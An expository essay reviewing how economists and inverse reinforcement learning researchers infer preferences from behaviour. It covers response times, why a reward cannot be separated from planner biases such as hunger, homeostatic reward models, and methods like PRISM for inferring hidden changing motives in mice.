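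People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this pattern in *Time Will Tell* (2018 working paper, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021) to infer how strongly people prefer an option without asking them to name prices.

The starting point is the same difficulty as in the snack example. Someone who usually picks one option may still value the other more on average, if she has strong reasons the few times she picks it. Those rare choices should be quick. Suppose a person picks the chocolate bar 80% of the time, taking three seconds because she only slightly prefers it, and picks fruit 20% of the time, taking one second because she feels stuffed. An analyst who saw her response times would have reason not to conclude that she prefers chocolate on average.

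Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into an exact condition. Let p be the share of choices that go to option x, with the rest going to y. Let F(x)(t) be the share of the x choices that the person has made within t seconds, and F(y)(t) the same for y. If x wins more than half the time and

F(y)(t) ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × F(x)(t) for every t,

then her average utility from x is at least as high as from y, whatever the distribution of her taste shocks. In other words, if the analyst counts all the choices made within any given time, x must never be behind. In the snack example, all the fruit choices and none of the chocolate choices are complete after two seconds, so the condition fails and the analyst can't draw a conclusion. If the fruit choices had taken five seconds instead, he could infer that she prefers chocolate on average.

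When taste shocks are symmetric, so that large swings are equally common in both directions, the condition always holds for the option with the higher average utility. An analyst who uses it therefore loses nothing if the usual softmax model is correct, and avoids an error if it isn't. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends the use of response times to surveys, where they can help reveal group preferences and correct for biased answers.

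For internal states, the weak point is the assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences. Random variation in speed isn't a problem if it comes from an independent source, but hunger or fatigue could change a person's tastes and her speed at the same time. If she decides everything faster when hungry, an analyst will mistake her haste for strong preferences and give her hungry choices too much weight.

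Whether this happens probably depends on the internal state and the task. In Zhang's experiment, the tired participants took about as long to state their payments as the fresh ones, so the method might work for moderate fatigue. The method would be harder to apply to Ariely and Loewenstein's study of arousal, where the extra tasks could have slowed the students regardless of how strongly they felt.

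## What inverse reinforcement learning must assume to separate values from distortions

Most of the economists' solutions need special data, such as prices in money paid at a distant date or internal states that researchers assign at random. Inverse reinforcement learning usually has only records of ordinary behaviour, so it relies on an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do.

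### Leaving hunger out of the model

A hypothetical person picks an unhealthy snack over fruit 78% of the time when hungry and 26% of the time when sated, as the Amsterdam employees did when they ordered for the state they were already in. An analyst has thousands of her choices but no record of her hunger. Each choice affects only what she eats next, so the Q value of an option is its reward. Under the softmax rule with σ set to 1, the snack's reward minus the fruit's reward equals the log-odds of choosing the snack.

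If 80% of the records come from hungry moments, she picks the snack in 67.6% of all records (0.8 × 78% + 0.2 × 26%), and the learned reward puts the snack 0.74 points above fruit. If only 20% come from hungry moments, she picks the snack in 36.4% of all records, and the learned reward puts it 0.56 points below fruit. The learned reward favors fruit whenever less than about 46% of the records come from hungry moments.

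A delivery app mostly records people when they are hungry, and a canteen survey after lunch mostly records them when they are full. Two companies could therefore learn opposite rewards from the same customer, even though her tastes are the same and only the timing of the records differs.

Recording her hunger corrects the predictions, because the analyst can then estimate a separate gap for each internal state (1.27 when she is hungry and −1.05 when she is sated) and reproduce both percentages exactly. But these numbers don't show whether hunger changes what is good for her or leads her to choose something worse.

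### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of behavioural data can by itself separate a person's values from her distortions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) equals her policy, which is what she does in every environment state.

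Even if the analyst knows a person's policy and environment perfectly, for any reward function there is some planner that turns that reward into that policy. One such planner simply outputs the person's policy whatever the reward is. A woman who eats a burger every day may therefore love burgers, hate them or not care, depending on the planner.

The ambiguity is much milder when a person chooses well by her own standards. It comes from the function h, which can change her rewards without changing her behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that this is the only ambiguity for a softmax chooser whose discount factor and transition probabilities are known. Data from other environments can reduce it, but may not help if the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores the reward can fit her behaviour in those environments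 too.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that shows how badly a machine acting on her behalf could do if it cannot rule out any reward. Whatever policy it chooses, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Three accounts of the same hungry person

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann add a yes-or-no variable whose only effect is to change what the person does. They use it to represent manipulation, such as by an advertisement, but hunger can take its place. At least three planner-reward pairs then fit the person who picks the snack 78% of the time when hungry and 26% of the time when sated. The gaps below are the reward of the snack minus the reward of fruit:

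| | Gap when hungry | Gap when sated | What the planner adds to the snack's appeal | What to serve her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hunger changes her values** | +1.27 | −1.05 | Nothing | The snack when hungry, fruit when sated |
| **Hunger distorts her choices** | −1.05 | −1.05 | +2.31 when hungry | Always fruit |
| **Fullness distorts her choices** | +1.27 | +1.27 | −2.31 when sated | Always the snack |

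The reward gap and the planner's contribution add up to the same numbers in every row, apart from rounding, so all three pairs predict the same choices. They differ only in the values they assign her, and so in what a helpful assistant should bring her.

The last row would not look odd if the internal state were depression instead of fullness. When someone in a low mood turns down food she usually enjoys, her friends tend to think the mood is hiding a preference she still has. The table looks lopsided because of what people already believe about fullness, and they did not get that belief from the 78% and 26% figures.

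Orders placed in advance are some evidence against the view in the middle row, that the employees valued fruit throughout. In Amsterdam, even employees who were full chose the unhealthy snack more often when ordering for a time when they would be hungry. Hunger at the moment of choice can't explain that. To keep the view, an analyst would need a planner that also reacts to hunger the person only expects. Such a planner fits the orders, though most people would find it contrived.

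### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists routinely choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this remedy using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They construct three absurd pairs that fit any policy:

- The planner always outputs the observed policy, and the reward is zero everywhere. She wants nothing.
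- The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. She is perfectly rational, whatever she does.
- The planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. She always does the worst thing possible.

A program that contains a fitting pair of planner and reward can produce her policy with one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward". No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

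A believable pair of planner and reward function probably needs more information, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information is not in the policy, because judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions. They support this conjecture with examples rather than a proof.

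Even if simplicity did favour a believable pair of planner and reward, it could not determine the reward's sign. Reversing every reward and using a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it is given produces the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the program. But a machine that maximised the reversed reward would do the person as much harm as it could.

Complexity depends on the programming language, so one could design a language that describes the right planner-reward pair in one character, but only if one already knew the pair. Penalising slow programs does not remove the absurd pairs either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs above, but one could get around this by combining two of them, with each covering some of the situations.

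People can still know what others want despite the theorem. They judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as acting reasonably.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only with two particular cards, but he bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect him to win because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see whether she was calculating odds or reading his face, we would know which she wanted, provided we could tell what each step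 in her thinking represented.

### Specifying the bias and inferring it jointly with preferences

One way to supply the missing assumption is to write down a short list of possible biases and let the data choose among them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for people walking to lunch. They describe a person by a bundle θ that contains the value of each restaurant to her, her beliefs about which ones are open, how noisy her choices are, how steeply she discounts the future and whether she foresees her own temptations. Bayes' rule then gives

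P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

A program goes through a grid of possible combinations of preference and bias. For each combination, it calculates how likely a person with that preference and bias would be to take the observed path, then multiplies this by the prior probability P(θ), which is the same for every combination within fixed limits. This gives a probability for each combination.

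The discounting is hyperbolic: a reward d steps away is divided by 1 + kd, which makes nearby rewards disproportionately tempting. Suppose that k is 1 and a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice. She ignores a doughnut shop four steps away and sets off for a vegetarian café seven steps away. On the way, she goes into another branch of the doughnut shop, two steps before the café. At the start, the nearer doughnut is worth 10/5 = 2 to her, so she heads for the café only if it is worth more than 16. One step from the second shop, the doughnut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the café is three steps away, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than 20. A café value between 16 and 20 therefore explains the whole walk, whereas a model without this bias has to treat part of it as random error.

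Evans and colleagues also gave their program three walks by one person. She ended up at the doughnut shop twice and once took a longer route to the café that passed no doughnut shop. The program estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. When its model did not allow for time inconsistency, it inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought that the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues treat this as agreement with the program, but the evidence is weak. They report a 95% margin of error of 7 points, but it should be about 14 for 50 people giving one answer each, so the judges may have been evenly split. In another experiment, 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation for a single walk, but they had already seen two walks that suggested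 a preference for the café. People without this background more often thought that the walker liked the shop she went to or did not know what was open.

Agreement with people would show only that the program shares their normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues recognise this and list the search for another standard as a priority for future work.

Any given record of the hungry person's choices is equally probable under all three accounts. By Bayes' rule, an analyst who starts by giving the accounts probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% will therefore have the same probabilities after observing a million snacks. The lunch walks are informative because hyperbolic discounting produces a specific pattern of choices that a change in the value of doughnuts could not easily produce. The projection bias formula similarly specifies how hunger affects choices. But the estimates of *a* from the Amsterdam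 data assumed that people who chose in the same state in which they would eat revealed their true tastes. That assumption selected the first account before the calculation began.

A bias can even make preferences easier to infer, if it is modeled correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing between two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from her path. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers.

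The difficulty is specifying the bias correctly. Ho and Griffiths (2021) write in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that engineers often ask them for an up-to-date model of human behaviour to plug into their systems, and they have to reply that none exists. Psychologists have identified many biases, but it is hard to know which will dominate in a new situation. Neural networks trained on choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles predict such choices better than the classic psychological theories do. But better prediction would not distinguish the three accounts of the hungry person, because they already predict her choices equally well.

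### Recent models of limited foresight and attention

Newer methods model human planning more realistically, but they still have to assume something about how people plan. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that each person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some environment states than in others. They tested their method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 drivers overtaking cars on a simulated highway. It predicted 65% of the pedestrians' moves and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method.

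The improvement does not show that the method divided behaviour correctly between values and planning. Simple imitation, which learns no reward, predicted 69% and 79% of the moves. The learned reward favoured walking forward over standing still in all ten types of road situation that Kim and colleagues examined, but in six of them participants stood still more often than they walked forward. The method attributes this waiting to how participants planned, but under a different model of planning it could reflect a preference for caution. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that inferring the reward requires an assumption about planning.

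They also compared their estimates with questionnaires as an outside check. More anxious pedestrians varied less in how far they looked ahead, with a correlation of about −0.3, but this was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for performance in the game. A similar check could help with hunger or mood, although it would need a stronger relationship.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) studies drivers who overlook some of what is on the road. In one simulation, a driver who tends not to notice ice drives over two icy patches. Standard IRL assumes the driver sees everything, so it can explain the route only by adding a reward for driving on ice, more randomness or different discounting. Even with all of these, its best imitation drove erratically, sometimes missed the destination and mostly avoided the second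 patch.

A poor fit can therefore reveal a wrong planner, at least when the analyst restricts what the reward can depend on. There is no poor fit in the hungry person's case, because a separate reward for each internal state fits her choices perfectly. Banerjee and colleagues also simplified their task by assuming they knew the true reward, so they only had to infer what the driver overlooked. They left inferring both together to future work and tested the method only on simulated drivers.

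*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the person is still learning and will eventually act well. It proves guarantees for some ways of inferring her reward and shows that guarantees are impossible in other cases. The assumption might suit tiredness better than hunger, since Zhang's participants learned to allow for their tiredness but the employees in Amsterdam had not learned to allow for their hunger.

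### When even the right bias is not enough

An analyst who knows exactly how a person discounts the future may still be unable to work out what would be best for that person. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove this for almost every form of non-exponential discounting in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. Exponential discounting shrinks a reward by the same factor for each additional step of delay.

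In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home zero. Someone who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t values the full plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. She joins and then doesn't exercise if she fails to foresee this change, but never joins if she foresees it.

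Suppose her rewards are instead 14 for joining, −46 for exercising and −30 for going home after joining, with the others unchanged. The full plan is still worth 14 − 46/2 + 30/3 = 1 to her at the start. After she joins, exercising is worth −31 and going home −30, so she still prefers going home by one point. She behaves exactly as before, whether or not she foresees her change of mind, and even if her choices follow the softmax rule.

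The two sets of rewards nevertheless lead to different advice. An adviser who wants to correct her impatience might use exponential discounting with a factor of 0.9. Under the original rewards, joining and exercising is then worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so she should do it. Under the new rewards, it is worth 14 − 41.4 + 24.3 = −3.1, so she should stay at home. The advice differs because the changes to the rewards cancel out under her own discounting but not under the adviser's.

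Skalse and Abate show that this kind of problem arises in nearly all environments that end after a limited number of steps, whenever the person and the adviser discount the first step of delay differently. Unlimited data from the same environment would not help. The adviser could exclude the second set of rewards by setting the value of going home to zero, as economists usually do, but the person's behaviour can't show whether zero is right.

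The theorem does not cover hunger directly, but an assistant that corrects for hunger would face a similar difficulty. It would also infer rewards from distorted choices and use them to recommend what the person would do without the distortion.

### Learning the bias instead of specifying it

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) try to avoid assuming a particular bias in advance, because a wrong assumption can do harm. In their example, a graduate student allows two weeks for a paper, works late into the night and misses the deadline. A system that wrongly attributed this to a craving for immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student could keep writing.

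In one approach, researchers first observe people in some tasks where the reward is already known. A neural network learns from these tasks how people turn rewards into actions. The researchers then hold the network fixed and search for the reward that would make it reproduce people's behaviour in new tasks. The method must assume that people plan the same way across similar tasks.

Shah and colleagues tested how well a network could infer rewards from the behavior of simulated people moving around small mazes. Some of these people were optimal, and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each type also had a version that made random errors. The researchers scored each inferred reward by the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing it. The average score was 67% when they trained the network to treat people as optimal, 80% when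 they trained it to treat them as softmax choosers, and 89% when it learned from tasks with known rewards.

But the network was only an approximate planner. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact calculation scored 98.1% and the learned planner scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, but their detailed results are more favourable to learning. The exact calculation did better for all six types of people who made no random errors, while the learned planner did better for five of the six types who made random errors, often by a wide margin.

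They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together without any known rewards. When the network started out as a nearly optimal planner, this worked almost as well, scoring about 85%. Without that starting point, one version predicted 72% of the optimal person's moves in new mazes, more than the versions that had it, but planning with the reward it inferred earned less than 3% of the available reward. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice, since the version that predicted behavior better inferred a much worse reward.

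Applying the method to hunger would require tasks in which researchers know what a hungry person wants. They could pay hungry people to collect points in a game and observe how hunger changes their planning. Researchers might learn that hunger makes people careless or short-sighted, but not whether it distorts their choice of a snack, because the game rewards them with points, not food. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

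### Accepting a wrong model

Any model of human choice will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be almost exactly right about their behaviour and still lead to a reward that is very far from the truth. The proof relies on a person whose behaviour departs from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

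Their more encouraging result is that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model

The error in the model is the average gap between the actual and predicted choice probabilities, measured by KL divergence. The constant c is larger when choice probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. The result requires, roughly, that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, but the bound held in simulations of short-sighted people and people who underestimated chance.

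They also asked ten people to land a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching landing pads off to one side. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards how these people played, the inferred location of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

Large commercial systems also suggest that an imperfect model can be useful. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used IRL to learn route preferences from 110 million trips, improving the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Matching the routes people usually take can improve a route planner even if their reasons for taking them remain unknown.

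An assistant meant to correct for hunger needs more than this. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward would fit the data if the analyst knew the true planner, and they measure model error by comparing the model with how a person with the true reward would behave. An analyst studying a hungry person knows neither the true planner nor the true reward. If hunger changes her values, a softmax model with a separate reward for each internal state has no error, but if hunger distorts her choices, the same model overestimates the value of the snack by 2.31 points whenever she is hungry. The records of her choices are identical in both cases, so the analyst can't calculate the bound.

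Another option is to give some choices less weight than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies, from one comparison to the next, how rational a reward model assumes people to be. It criticises earlier methods for giving less weight to every answer in a situation that invites bias, including answers from people who avoided the bias. The same objection applies to ignoring everything a hungry person chooses. She still picks fruit 22% of the time when hungry, and if hunger biases her towards the snack, those choices are especially good evidence that she values fruit. But giving them extra weight for that reason means already assuming that hunger distorts her choices.

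## Estimating rewards that change with an internal state

Giving a hungry person's choices more or less weight still produces one reward for all her internal states. A reward r(x,a,z) can instead depend explicitly on the internal state z. An analyst who knows z can fit this reward with ordinary methods, but otherwise has to infer both z and the reward from the same behaviour.

### Worms raised with and without food

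When z has been recorded, the analyst can sort the data by z and fit each part separately. Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) did this for the roundworm *C. elegans* in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. They raised worms at 20°C, some with plenty of food and some with none, then moved them to a food-free plate that was warmer at one end. In this test, worms raised with food head towards 20°C, and worms raised without food move away from it.

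Yamaguchi and colleagues wanted to know how the worms do this. A worm can't see where it is on the plate, so they described its environment state by the temperature around it and how fast that temperature changes as it crawls. They also assumed that a worm tends to keep crawling in the same direction, and that turning away from this path is costly. If p(x′|x) is the probability that this tendency alone would take it from x to x′, the probability that it actually goes there is

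p(x′|x)·exp(v(x′)) / Σ p(y|x)·exp(v(y))

The sum runs over all next environment states y, and v is the long-run value of each one. This is the softmax rule, weighted by how likely each move is by default. The researchers tracked groups of 80 to 150 worms for an hour on plates with three temperature ranges. For each feeding condition, they searched for the values that made the recorded paths most likely, with a penalty for large jumps in value between similar environment states.

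The worms raised with food valued a steady 20°C most, and they used two strategies. In directed migration, they favoured warming when they were too cold and cooling when they were too hot, which took them efficiently to 20°C. In isothermal migration, they crawled along lines of constant temperature, whatever that temperature was. The starved worms used only isothermal migration. They valued 20°C less than the temperatures around it, and seemed to respond to the temperature itself but not to how fast it was changing.

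The starved worms differed from the others in more than hunger. They had lived at 20°C without food, so they could have learned that 20°C means no food. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that directed migration comes from learning to associate a temperature with food. If so, the two groups may want food equally but expect to find it in different places. Researchers who fit a separate reward to each group would then attribute this difference in belief to the reward. To isolate hunger, they would have to raise all the worms in the same way and vary only how long ago they last ate.

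### Reward as the relief of a bodily deficit

The number of separate rewards to estimate also grows quickly. Ten levels of hunger and ten levels of thirst already require a hundred, each estimated from its own data. A rule that connects the rewards would need far less data.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose such a rule. They describe the body by a list H of quantities that it regulates, such as glucose and temperature. Each quantity h has an ideal level h*. The drive, which measures how far the body is from its ideal, is

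D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where the sum runs over all the quantities, and n and m set how sharply the drive rises with the deficit. If an outcome changes the body by K, its reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

r(H,K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose that n is 4 and m is 2, that a burger supplies three units of energy, and that a salad supplies one. The rewards for the office worker are then:

| Her condition | Burger | Salad |
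|---|---|---|
| **4 units short of energy** | +15 | +7 |
| **1 unit short of energy** | −3 | +1 |
| **4 units short of energy and 4 short of water** | +6.6 | +4.3 |

She prefers the burger when she is very hungry. When she is nearly full, she prefers the salad, because the burger would take her past her ideal level. Thirst makes both meals less rewarding, since neither relieves it. Her wants change, but they all follow from one formula, so this is a clear case of a stable preference in the sense of a fixed rule.

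Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent who maximises the discounted total of these rewards also minimises the discounted total of its deviations from the ideal. The result depends on discounting, because without it rises and falls in the drive cancel out and only the starting and final conditions matter. A worker who went hungry all afternoon and made up for it at dinner would get the same total reward as one who ate on time. The function h(x) can change a person's rewards without changing her behaviour because of the same kind of cancellation. With discounting, early relief counts for more, so the agent has a reason to eat sooner.

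The rule also explains why animals act before they have a deficit. In one experiment, researchers gave animals a cue every day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept its temperature closer to the ideal overall. To explain why an animal heated itself, an analyst would need to know not only its current temperature but also the internal state it had learned to expect.

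Researchers have since extended the theory to how the brain adjusts learned values to the body's needs. A similar idea works for needs that are not physiological. In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated agent with the sole goal of surviving as long as possible, and it learned when to put energy, safety or achievement first.

These models predict behaviour from a rule. To infer the rule from behaviour, an analyst would need to know or estimate the ideal levels, and to know how each meal affects the body. That may be feasible for glucose or salt, but it is hard to say what the ideal level of sexual arousal would be, or what unit would measure a low mood.

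Where the rule applies, an analyst can use it to identify mistaken choices by a standard independent of the person's behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates from taste how much a food will relieve a deficit, and that very tasty food can mislead it and cause overeating. Measurements of the body could reveal this mistake. But they would show only what keeps the body stable, and someone fasting for religious reasons has decided that something else matters more.

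### How behaviour can reveal an unrecorded state

Most records of behaviour contain no measurement of the internal state z, but an analyst can still detect the state if it lasts long enough to affect several choices in a row.

Suppose the person who picks an unhealthy snack 78% of the time when hungry and 26% when sated is hungry at half of her sittings. She then picks the snack 52% of the time overall. If she makes only one choice per sitting, her data look the same as those of someone whose probability is always 52%. If she makes two choices per sitting, both in the same state, she will pick the snack twice in about 34% of sittings, compared with 27% for the person whose probability never changes. The excess shows that something connects the two choices in a sitting.

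Three choices per sitting are just enough to work out both percentages and how often each internal state occurs, provided there are exactly two states and nothing else connects the choices. A taste for variety would break the second condition, because someone who has just eaten crisps may want an apple next.

Methods for inferring hidden internal states look for the same kind of pattern in much longer sequences. Researchers have tested several of these methods on data from one experiment, which Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. Mice moved freely for seven hours through a dark maze with 127 nodes, where they could turn left or right, go back or stay put. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could find water at one end of the maze. Another ten had not been deprived of water, and there was no water in their maze.

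### Rewards that drift

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, assume that a mouse's motives change gradually. They write the reward for being at node x at time t as

r(x,t) = Σ α(k,t)·u(k,x)

Each u(k,x) is a "goal map", which assigns a fixed reward to every node, and α(k,t) is the weight on map k at time t. One map might assign reward only to the water port and another only to the entrance, where the mice live. As a mouse drinks, the weight on the water map falls and the weight on the home map rises. The method assumes that each weight changes in small random steps, because thirst, hunger and fatigue usually change slowly compared with individual decisions.

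This structure makes the problem manageable by reducing how many numbers must be estimated. Two goal maps and their weights require 1,254 numbers, while a separate reward for each of 127 nodes at each of 500 time steps would require 63,500. A computer estimates the maps and weights by adjusting the maps with the weights fixed, then the weights with the maps fixed, and repeating both steps until the fit stops improving.

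For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues recovered one map centred on the water and another centred on home. In one of the two groups, they also found a map that rewarded exploration. However, the weights have no natural scale, since doubling a map and halving its weight leaves the reward unchanged. If the weight on the water map falls by half, the reward from water has halved, but the weight alone can't be used to compare how thirsty different mice are.

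The method also assumes that the weights change over time in the same way in every recorded journey. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, point out that the journeys must therefore be very similar, or the analyst must first sort them into similar groups. The journeys of office workers who get hungry at different times would not be similar enough.

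### Rewards that switch

A mouse may instead pursue one goal at a time and switch suddenly between goals. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the mouse has a small number of reward functions and that a Markov chain controls which one is active, so the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. If a thirsty mouse has a 5% chance of losing its thirst at each step, that chance is the same whether it has been thirsty for two steps or two hundred.

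Their method predicted the mice's moves better than Ashwood and colleagues' did, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that motives probably change in steps. However, their method also predicted better in a simulated test where both methods used a single, unchanging reward. They attribute this to solving for the reward more accurately, which could also account for some of the advantage in the maze.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue against sharp boundaries between behaviours. A mouse grooming its side is also turning, so they represent behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable patterns. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, allow for both abrupt and gradual change. They found that mice hunting crickets switched between a few objectives during a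 hunt, and that the rewards of mice learning a maze changed as they learned. The right assumption may therefore depend on the behaviour. Hunger builds gradually, but a person might ignore it for hours and then abruptly leave her desk to find food.

A Markov chain has a more serious weakness as a model of bodily needs. In this model, a thirsty mouse that has just drunk is as likely to remain thirsty at the next step as one that has not. Ke and colleagues' method, SWIRL, lets the chance of switching between states depend on the animal's location. A mouse near the water port has probably just drunk and may look for something else, while a mouse far away may have become thirsty again. SWIRL also lets the reward depend on the animal's most recent locations. It outperformed versions without this history on two animal datasets.

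SWIRL handles history by treating every combination of recent locations as a separate environment state. Sheng and colleagues calculate that a history of two locations in the maze produces 16,129 combinations. A history of three would produce more than two million. This growth rules out long histories, even though a person's hunger at noon may depend on what she has eaten since the previous evening.

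### PRISM step by step

Sheng and colleagues' Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model, or PRISM, replaces the explicit list of past locations with a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary of the past at each step. They call the hidden variable z an "intention". The method works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses the number of reward functions, and the computer starts with rough guesses for the rewards and the network.
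2. For every recorded move, the network uses the history to give each reward a weight. The computer multiplies this weight by the probability of the move under that reward, then rescales the results to add up to one.
3. The computer trains the network so that its weights come closer to the probabilities from step 2.
4. It fits each reward again by IRL, counting each move in proportion to the probability that this reward was active.
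5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a stopping rule is met.

Suppose there are two rewards, one for going home and one for finding water. Based on the mouse's history, the network gives home a weight of 0.7 and water a weight of 0.3. The mouse then turns towards the water port, a move with a probability of 0.1 under the home reward and 0.8 under the water reward. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.07 for home and 0.24 for water. Dividing each by their sum, 0.31, gives a probability of 0.23 for home and 0.77 for water. In step 4, the turn therefore counts as about a quarter of an example of going home and three quarters of an example of looking for water.

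Sheng and colleagues prove that the computer can do steps 3 and 4 separately without approximation. On the maze data, the whole procedure took about 140 rounds and five minutes on a laptop graphics chip.

### Tests on frustration and thirst

To test PRISM where they knew the truth, Sheng and colleagues simulated an agent that gets frustrated. It moves around a five-by-five grid, either heading for a goal in one corner or giving up and returning to the opposite corner. Each barrier it meets adds one to a hidden counter and raises the chance of switching by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. The agent is therefore three times as likely to switch after a third barrier as after a first. A Markov chain can't represent this because it has no memory of the earlier barriers. Fatigue might build up in a similar way.

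Using 1,024 simulated journeys, PRISM predicted new moves better than the other methods tested, and its estimate of the agent's intention followed the hidden counter. The recovered rewards were less impressive. Sheng and colleagues measured the error in the long-run values that these rewards produced. PRISM's error was 2.40 for the goal and 5.60 for giving up, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for Zhu and colleagues' method. A standard method with one reward did better than PRISM for the goal, at 2.06, and worse for giving up, at 6.74, although Sheng and colleagues write that PRISM had the lowest error for both.

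For the maze, Sheng and colleagues used the ten thirsty mice and divided the records into 238 sequences of 500 steps. With three rewards, PRISM recovered maps that corresponded to seeking water, going home and exploring. It had a log-likelihood of −0.65 on data held out from training, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms averaged over steps, the models gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 52% and 48%. The gain from having several rewards is larger than this difference between methods:

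| Number of rewards in PRISM | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | −0.87 | 42% |
| **2** | −0.76 | 47% |
| **3** | −0.65 | 52% |
| **4** | −0.59 | 56% |
| **5** | −0.55 | 58% |
| **6** | −0.52 | 59% |

These scores may be too favourable. In the maze, the network sets the weights after receiving the mouse's current move as well as its location, so the move counts twice, once in the weights and again in the probabilities they multiply. If the test scores use the same weights, they partly reflect a move the network has already received, not only its ability to predict one. Extra rewards could then raise the score even if the mice had no further internal states, because the network could pick whichever reward best fitted the move.

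### Looking for the fewest switches

Many time-varying rewards can fit the same behaviour, and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* looks for the one that changes least often. Its algorithm works backwards from the last time step, extending an interval for as long as a single reward could explain all the behaviour in it, and then starts a new one. The paper proves that no other explanation has fewer changes, and that the computing time grows slowly enough for the method to be practical.

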